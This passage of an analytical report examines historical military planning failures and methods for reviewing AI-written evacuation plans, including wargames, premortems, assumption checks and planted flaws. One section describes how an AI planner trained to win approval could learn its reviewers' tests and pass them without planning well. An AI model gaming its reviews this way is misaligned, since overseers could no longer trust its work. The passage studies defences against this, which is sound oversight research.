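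| Helicopters launched | Chance of at least six, if each drops out 10% of the time | Chance of at least six, if each drops out 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 92% |
| 11 | more than 99.9% | 97% |
| 12 | more than 99.9% | 99% |

The planners chose eight because 18 months of fleet-wide records for this type of helicopter seemed to show that eight gave an acceptable risk. Holloway's group concluded that a planner without constraints would probably have asked for at least 10, and perhaps 11 or 12. The declassified report gives no failure rate for either judgment. Three dropouts among eight helicopters are about six times as likely at a failure rate of 25 percent as at 10 percent. This suggests that the higher rate was the true one, but a single night is a very small sample.

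### Why the dust made spare helicopters less useful

Calculations like these assume that each helicopter's problems are independent of the others'. Dust violates this assumption because all the helicopters fly through it on the same night.

Suppose the route is clear on 80 percent of nights, and on those nights each helicopter has a 10 percent chance of dropping out. On the other 20 percent there is dust, and the chance rises to 40 percent. The average chance is 16 percent. A planner who used this average and assumed that the helicopters fail independently would calculate that a force of eight has an 88 percent chance of keeping at least six. The correct figure is 83 percent, because the failures cluster on the dusty nights.

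The error matters more when the planner adds spares. With 12 helicopters, a calculation that treats failures as independent gives about one failed mission in 1,000, while the correct figure is about one in 30. Spares protect well against scattered mechanical faults but much less against a cause that affects the whole force. On the night of the mission, the dust also delayed the helicopters that got through by 50 to 85 minutes. Holloway's group thought this delay could have endangered the next stage even if all six helicopters at Desert One had been working.

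Besides dust, the dropouts had a lack of information in common. The pilot who turned back was about 25 minutes from clear air, and he said later that he would probably have continued if he had known that the weather at Desert One was good. The crew of the leading transport plane knew this, but the force was keeping radio silence and nobody told him. The crew that abandoned its helicopter after the blade warning followed normal procedure, but did not know that this model had flown more than 38,000 hours without anyone finding a crack of the kind the warning was meant to detect. With better information, one or both of these helicopters might have reached Desert One, and one more would have been enough for the mission to continue.

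### How secrecy weakened the whole plan

Most of these problems came partly from the need for secrecy. The rescue depended on surprise, so almost any single secrecy measure was easy to defend. The planners limited the number of helicopters to reduce the risk of detection. They did not send an aircraft ahead to check the weather, because someone on the ground might notice the extra flight. They also separated the weather forecasters from the pilots and never rehearsed the whole operation with all its forces together.

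Separating the forecasters from the pilots had the clearest effect. The plan's weather annex included a table showing how often suspended dust occurred, by place and month. The helicopter pilots said nobody had told them about it, and the dust took them by surprise. The forecast for that night did not predict long stretches of poor visibility. A reviewer could have found the table correct and approved the flight plan based on the forecast. To find the problem, somebody had to ask whether the pilots had seen the table.

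Secrecy also limited the review. Early on, the planners considered having a few experienced outsiders examine the plan as it developed, but decided against it, so in effect they reviewed their own work. They tried to make up for this by testing each part in exercises, and the Holloway group called this work painstaking. But the group thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed weaknesses in command, such as the confusion at Desert One about who was giving the orders.

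The Joint Chiefs heard three briefings but gave up their usual staff support. Holloway's group found no sign that anyone had issued a complete written plan before the mission. The group recommended a standing panel of senior officers to review secret plans without helping to write them. It thought independent reviewers could have improved almost every other part of the operation.

### A decisive flaw, or a gamble that failed?

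The group examined 23 issues and considered 11 of them major, including secrecy, the size of the helicopter force, the dust and the lack of independent review. It concluded unanimously that "no one action or lack of action caused the operation to fail." It also thought that adopting all its alternatives would not have guaranteed success.

The decision to abort had a simple explanation, even though the plan's flaws may seem to have been spread too thinly for anyone to find. The group named two direct causes, the unexpected number of helicopter failures and the poor visibility. Without the dust, or with one more working helicopter, the force would have had the six it needed. Nobody can say whether the rescue would then have succeeded, since the most dangerous part was still to come.

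This case shows all three ways a plan can fail. The main one was accumulated risk, made worse by causes that affected several helicopters at once. The plan also had an omission, because nobody made sure that the pilots learned about the dust. And the planners relied on a claim that proved false, that forecasters could reliably predict clear weather along the route.

The planners knew about both main weak points beforehand. After an exercise in mid-January, they listed weather and helicopter reliability among the problems that needed more work. They had already identified weather as crucial, and over time they raised the number of helicopters from four to eight. The report doesn't name anyone who warned that eight would still be too few, so it is unclear whether anyone gave that warning and was ignored.

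As with the Bay of Pigs, the people in charge arguably understood the risk and accepted it. The planners believed that more helicopters would make detection more likely, and the mission did stay secret until the aircraft had left Iran. Despite its many criticisms, Holloway's group thought the decision to go ahead was justified and the chance of success had been good. If so, the mission was a reasonable gamble that failed, and a better review might have approved it too.

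This account convincingly explains the number of helicopters, but not the dust. Leaders can only accept a risk they know about, and the pilots who would fly through the dust did not know that it was likely enough to appear in the weather annex. Independent reviewers who could talk to both the forecasters and the pilots would have had a good chance of finding this problem.

### What two failures can't establish

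Investigators who know how an operation ended also know which details to look for. The Holloway group admitted this about its own work, writing that the planners may have had good statistical reason to think eight helicopters were the best compromise, and that any later investigation was almost bound to collect new data showing why eight was too few. The group also listed issues that had made no difference to the outcome, so the length of its list is a poor measure of how bad the plan was.

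The Chiefs' evaluation of the Trinidad plan is less open to this objection, because they wrote it before the landing. Hindsight still affects which of its warnings seem important, and a reader in February 1961 would have had to guess. Besides weak supply lines and possible jets, the Chiefs worried that Castro's forces might set fire to sugar cane to hide targets in smoke, that troop flights might give the operation away, and that local civilians might get in the way at the airstrip. Taylor's group listed none of these last three among the immediate causes of failure.

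Much of the other evidence on the Bay of Pigs comes from people explaining a failure they had taken part in, and the notes of their testimony paraphrase what they said. According to the National Security Archive (2026), CIA director John McCone burned most of the 20 copies of a highly critical internal report on the operation, and the report became public only after the archive obtained its release in the late 1990s.

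The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Both operations are well documented largely because they failed. Successful operations seldom lead to inquiries of this kind, so nobody knows how many of them had equally worrying reviews. Suppose that 20 of 100 approved plans fail, and that reviewers had expressed serious doubts about 18 of those 20 and about 64 of the 80 that succeeded. A plan with serious doubts would then fail 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for all plans. The doubts would be almost useless as a warning, even though reviewers had expressed them about nearly every plan that failed.

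Cases like these also leave out the failures that matter most for the obfuscated-arguments problem, which are those caused by flaws that nobody can find. Investigators can describe only the flaws they find, so these two cases provide little evidence about how often human plans fail this way.

A fairer test would use evaluations like the one the Chiefs wrote in February 1961, from both successful and failed operations. Experienced officers who did not know the outcomes could read the evaluations and predict which plans had failed.

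## Testing the whole plan instead of its steps

Admiral Holloway's group thought that a full rehearsal of the Iran rescue would probably have exposed weaknesses that the exercises on separate parts had missed. A rehearsal can show that a plan fails before anyone has worked out why. Several less demanding methods share some of that advantage, because they don't require the reviewer to find the false claim first.

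### Simulation and wargames

To simulate a plan, an analyst describes it as a set of quantities, has a computer vary the uncertain ones at random, and counts how often the plan succeeds. Suppose the port plan moves an average of 1,900 people a day, with a standard deviation of 300, and must average 1,800 to evacuate all 9,000 in five days. If each day's total is independent of the others, the plan succeeds in about 77 percent of runs. If a single cause, such as a shortage of crews, makes all five days good or bad together, the figure falls to about 63 percent. One analyst could build this simulation in a spreadsheet in a day and learn that the plan has little slack without checking any of its 400 claims.

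Simulation is good at revealing both accumulated risk and conflicts over any resource the analyst remembered to include, but it misses false figures the analyst copies from the plan.

A wargame adds an opponent who looks for weak points. A single game is a poor measure of how likely a plan is to fail, since a plan that fails 30 percent of the time will survive one game 70 percent of the time and three games in a row 34 percent of the time. But one convincing defeat can show that the plan is missing something.

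### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known example of such a defeat is Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command held from 24 July to 15 August 2002 to test a proposed way of winning wars quickly. It involved more than 13,500 service members and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The scenario was a crisis in the Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force, called Red, against the US force, called Blue.

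Blue had given Red a deadline to meet eight demands, and more Blue ships were entering the Gulf, so Van Riper struck first. He combined missiles and aircraft with attacks from commercial ships and defeated the simulated fleet in ten minutes.

Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, writes that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers, who ruled on results, then decided that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that they based the number on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

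In a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), General Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, agreed that Red had sunk the fleet but blamed the simulation. Real ships taking part had to stay in permitted sea lanes, and the software moved the simulated fleet to their positions, close to shore, where the Navy would not normally fight. The organizers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defenses, which had been firing at commercial traffic.

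These serious faults make the ten-minute defeat weak evidence about a real war. The naval officer recounted the losses after the organizers found another fault, which had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The recount saved only one cruiser, but it did not correct the fleet's position.

The defeat was better evidence about Blue's planning. Blue had noted in its intelligence summary of 15 July that Red seemed to be training to hit an important ship from the sea and the air at nearly the same time. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two thirds of the aircraft it would use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue. As with the dust table before the Iran rescue, someone in the force had the information, but it did not change what the force did.

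Restarting the game was reasonable, because thousands of troops were waiting and Kernan had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. The larger problem was that, according to Van Riper, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces in his place from 29 July. The controllers prepared to switch off air defenses that Blue had failed to destroy. When Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, they had Red surrender two of them. When Blue could not find Red's commander, they scripted his location each day until his scheduled death.

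Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. He said Van Riper had judged the event as an exercise, when it was an experiment with concepts to test and a fixed timetable. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the command's "most extensive and realistic assessment" of those concepts to date. The timetable explains why the controllers intervened, but a victory they arranged can't show that Blue's methods would have won. The event therefore tested those methods mainly in its first few days.

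A small civilian staff can avoid the worst of this with a one-day tabletop game. It needs a map, someone outside the staff to play the enemy, and a referee who did not help write the plan. The referee should write down the first result before anybody restarts the game, and the report to the commander should include it.

### Language models as opponents and reviewers

A language model could play the enemy a hundred times overnight, which no human team can do. But the model may play an enemy who thinks like the planner. People made this mistake in Millennium Challenge, when the staff who assessed Blue's attacks on Red's communications assumed that Red would switch to cell phones and satellites, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had planned to use couriers and signal lamps instead. If the model that wrote the port plan also plays the hostile army, it may never try shelling the ferry terminal,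 for the same reason that it didn't plan for that attack.

A staff could still use such games to collect ideas, since an officer can judge whether an enemy move is realistic. But the staff should not treat the model's win rate as the plan's chance of success unless somebody has compared the model's choices with those of real commanders.

Language models had mixed results as reviewers in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, though Scout's results suggest that training helps. None of these reviewers had to consider an enemy.

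### Red teams and premortems

A *red team* is a group whose job is to attack its own side's plan. One of its tools is the *premortem*, in which the leader tells people who know the plan that it has been carried out and has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, and the group then decides which are plausible and changes the plan.

A premortem lets the logistics officer at the port contribute without finding the false claim. Under the 2019 debate rules, the objection that "no port this size has ever moved 9,000 people in five days" would have lost because it doesn't identify a flaw. In a premortem, it is a good first entry on the list of reasons the plan might fail. The method is best suited to finding omissions and conflicts, because a story of failure involves many steps, but it does little to measure accumulated risk.

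The idea goes back to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They asked people to explain a future event, and those who imagined that it had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons than those who imagined that it might happen. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized the premortem, wrote in 2007 that this way of thinking improves people's ability to identify reasons *correctly* by 30 percent. But the experiment did not assess the quality of the reasons, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, so it does not show whether the extra ones were useful.

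Later studies have tested the technique more directly:

- Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a flu lockdown. The premortem reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did.
- Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges rated the risks without knowing which method a team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and more often found the ones that the real project had missed.
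- *Improving Planning*, a thesis, reports a trial in which teams of Army cadets, 52 in all, completed six field exercises under time pressure. They committed fewer fouls and fixated less when they used a premortem than when they used a standard military review, and took no longer.

The cadet trial is the most relevant because it measured how well teams carried out their plans. Lower confidence alone is weak evidence that a method works, since making people doubt every plan equally doesn't help them tell good plans from bad ones. In the lockdown study, confidence also rose most in the premortem group after people proposed solutions.

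Other results are less favorable. In the thesis's second experiment, the premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than asking for the worst case, though it produced more reasons in the third. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who predicted sports results or pursued goals of their own. The premortem reduced their confidence, but they blamed imagined failures more on luck and the weather, and did no more than others to improve their results. These problems may matter less for an AI-written plan, because the reviewers have no work of their own to defend.

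Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tested a related technique, in which students list reasons they might do badly on an exam. They could not replicate an earlier finding that this makes students more realistic about the exam. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) note that few controlled experiments compare methods of evaluating plans. It is also unclear how far results from the public apply to officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, describes earlier research as divided on whether officials share other people's biases.

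Reports from users are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly helped project teams identify risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, describe a red team that Miller led for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. He learned the technique from Van Riper, and his team learned something new from it in each of a couple of dozen reviews. That is an easy standard to meet, though, and neither report gives the number of plans that later failed.

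Miller and Rosenblum also warn that premortems can go wrong inside a government. Opponents of a plan can quote the list of problems against it, the list can leak, and participants can weaken the plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum held their premortem quietly and kept no written record, which lets participants speak frankly but prevents anyone from checking later which warnings were right. A small staff can hold a premortem in two hours, so most of its drawbacks are political.

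### Testing the assumptions that matter most

*Assumption-based planning* starts from what the plan takes for granted, whereas a premortem starts from failure and works back to causes. Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, developed the method for the Army, and Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set it out in *Assumption-Based Planning*. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), the summary of a later book by Dewar, explains that unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that leaders had forgotten they were making.

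Reviewers first list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning they could plausibly fail. For each of these, they choose a *signpost*, an event that would indicate the assumption is failing. They then add *shaping actions*, which make the assumption less likely to fail, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

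One such assumption at the port is that the ferry crews will report for duty. A signpost might be how many of them answer a call the evening before. As a shaping action, the task force could promise the crews' families places on the first ferry, and as a hedge it could keep a navy crew ready to sail.

The method can expose a false claim if the claim makes the list. If two of 400 claims are false, checking ten at random has only about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the analysts rank claims well enough to give each false claim an even chance of reaching the top ten, checking those ten has a 75 percent chance, assuming the two chances are independent and the checks are reliable. But in an obfuscated argument the false claims may not stand out, so the ranking may be little better than random.

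The method also shows when many steps depend on the same thing, such as one bridge. It finds omissions mainly where the plan has no hedge against an assumption failing.

There seems to be no controlled trial of whether the method leads to better plans. The Army did pay to develop and use it, which shows that someone thought it was worthwhile. When Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) applied it to Force XXI, the Army's program for its future force, they had to add a step that tried to connect the program's assumptions with its recommended actions. Reviewers of an AI-written plan may have to do the same, because the planner can list assumptions that have little to do with the plan's steps. For the port plan, three analysts could probably finish the ranking in a day, but checking even ten assumptions takes longer if one of them requires an engineer.

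### A second plan from the same order

Another way to test a plan is to have someone else solve the same problem. A second staff or a different model receives the order and the source documents, but not the first plan, and writes its own. The reviewer then compares the two. If one plan takes five days and the other nine, the reviewer knows at least one is wrong before finding the error. If only one includes fuel for the buses' return trip, the reviewer has found an omission in the other.

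Even good independent planners will miss many of the same points. On *MA-Bench*, models caught an average of 33 percent of the points that had to be inferred and 58 percent of those stated outright. At these rates, two models that miss points independently will both miss about 45 percent of the inferred points and 18 percent of the stated ones.

Shared errors make this worse. Suppose each of several models has a 20 percent chance of overlooking the weak ramp, and half of that chance comes from a shared cause, such as a misleading table in the port survey.

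| Models that write a plan | All overlook the ramp, if errors are independent | All overlook the ramp, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

After the second model, further models add almost nothing, because they can't remove the 10 percent that comes from the table.

No one knows how often different models make the same errors when they write military plans. In debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, large panels of different models gained from discussion, but this is only indirect evidence. Researchers could already measure the overlap in mission analysis errors from the published *MA-Bench* briefs and verdicts. If the models tend to miss the same points, a staff would know that it needs a person to write the second plan.

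A model can write the second plan in minutes, so most of the work is comparing the two. Even two sound plans will differ, perhaps because one uses the airfield more. The reviewer has to ignore such differences and follow up those that affect whether the evacuation can succeed.

### Planting flaws to measure the reviewers

A clean review means little unless the staff knows how often its reviewers catch flaws. To find out, the staff can plant errors in a copy of the plan and give it to reviewers who have not seen the original. Software engineers have used the same technique to estimate how many faults remain in a program. At the port, one altered copy might overstate the bridge's capacity, another might book the tugs twice, and a third might leave out the water for the stadium. Planting all three kinds of failure would also show the staff which kind its reviewers miss.

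The result affects how much a clean review lowers the chance of a fatal flaw. Suppose a plan has a 50 percent chance of containing one, and reviewers always pass a sound plan. A clean review lowers that chance to 23 percent if the reviewers catch 70 percent of such flaws, but only to 44 percent if they catch 20 percent.

Tests with human reviewers will be small. If reviewers catch seven of ten planted flaws, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. A staff can run an AI reviewer on 200 altered copies overnight, and 140 catches would narrow the range to about 63 to 76 percent. No published trial seems to have done this with military plans, although it would take few resources and would also measure automation bias directly.

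The measured rate at which reviewers catch planted flaws will probably be too high, because people can only plant flaws they have thought of, and the dangerous flaws in a real plan are those that nobody thought of. The staff must mark every altered copy clearly and destroy it afterward, so that nobody sends buses over a bridge because of a planted error.

### Letting events test the plan

The last method, *staged execution*, is to carry out part of the plan and see what happens. The commander puts the most informative steps first, sets a decision point after each stage, and delays any steps that can't be undone. For example, a loaded bus can drive onto the ferry ramp the evening before the evacuation. Unlike the other methods, this tests the claim about the ramp directly.

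Early stages are the most useful because they leave time to respond. Suppose the port moves 1,300 people a day instead of 1,800. A commander who acts after the first day has to move 1,925 a day from then on, about 7 percent more than planned. Waiting until after the third day raises that to 2,550 a day, or 42 percent more than planned.

In the Iran rescue, the rule requiring six working helicopters served its purpose by stopping the mission at Desert One. But eight people died during the withdrawal, and with the surprise gone, the same plan could hardly have worked a second time.

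Carrying out a plan in stages can expose all three kinds of failure if they appear early and affect something that someone measures. Failing tests seem to have helped AI agents recover from mistakes in software work, and a port commander needs similar warnings, such as an hourly count of people who have boarded. The method fails when an early step is irreversible or when trouble appears only at the end. A good first day does not show whether the task force can hold the coast road on the fifth. Trials also take time and may reveal the plan to the enemy.

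For a civilian staff, choosing the trials and decision points costs perhaps a day. The commander bears the rest of the cost.

### A planner that knows the test

One objection to all these methods is that an AI planner trained to win approval can learn what the reviewers do and write plans that pass. Millennium Challenge gives a human example. Kernan complained that Van Riper knew exactly when the organizers had to do certain things and could time his moves to match. The other side could also exploit the simulation. According to Van Riper, Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. A planner trained in that simulation would learn to rely on interceptors that did not exist.

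A staff can answer part of the objection by choosing the test after the planner has submitted its plan. If the reviewers close one of five supply routes at random, a planner that has prepared for only two of the closures will be caught three times in five. For the same reason, it helps to test the plan against a human opponent whose habits the planner has never seen.

Preparing for a test that closely resembles the operation improves the plan, even if the planner only wants to pass. For example, a planner might add a second ramp only because reviewers tend to close the first, but the plan would still have a second ramp. The margin requirement in prover-estimator debate has a similar effect. If the test is only a checklist, however, the planner can satisfy it by improving the plan's wording.

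Developers can weaken even a good test by training on its results, because the planner learns what the test overlooks. A command could withhold the records of some games and reviews from the developers, and compare the planner's results on those with its results on familiar tests. Much worse results on the withheld ones would suggest that the planner has learned to pass the familiar tests without learning to plan well.

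These replies do not address the fact that every test can miss a problem involving something it leaves out. If no simulation, game or second plan includes the harbor's only pilot, a plan that needs the pilot in two places at once will pass them all, even if the reviewers choose among them at random. People will probably discover the conflict only by inspecting the real port, or on the first day of the evacuation.

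### Three analysts and one week

Suppose the AI planner writes the port plan before the hostile army moves, and a civilian reviewer has three analysts and five working days to examine it. The order of the work matters because an analyst who has read the plan can no longer write an independent one.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two analysts outline their own plans from the order and the source documents, and get a full plan from another company's model. The third analyst reads the AI plan and lists its assumptions. |
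| 2 | Everyone compares the plans and follows up large differences. After a two-hour premortem, they choose the ten assumptions that matter most. |
| 3 | Two analysts check those ten with port engineers, the ferry company and weather records. The third totals each resource by hour and builds the simulation. |
| 4 | An outsider plays the hostile army in a tabletop game. The staff records the first result, repairs the plan and plays again. |
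| 5 | The staff proposes early trials, signposts and decision points, and writes its report. |

Planted flaws can be used only to test AI reviewers, which can check altered copies of the plan overnight. By the second day, all three analysts know the plan too well to be tested this way.

If the reviewer has only two days instead of a week, they should keep the comparison, the premortem, and calls about the three or four most important assumptions. These need no special tools, and together they can catch an impossible timetable, a missing step and a false claim about the ramp. The simulation would come next, because it is the only item in the table that quantifies accumulated risk. The tabletop game is harder to organize at short notice, and a hurried one can give false comfort.

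The report should give the commander the estimated chance of success, the assumptions that nobody could confirm, and the last moment at which the task force can still change course. It should also list what the staff did not check. About 390 of the 400 claims would still be unchecked, except for any that came up in the comparison or the game. If the port survey is wrong about something outside the ten chosen assumptions, the analysts' own plans probably contain the same mistake. A civilian staff may not know what other operations need the same ships. Nobody can confirm before the morning the ferry crews are due that they will come to work under fire.
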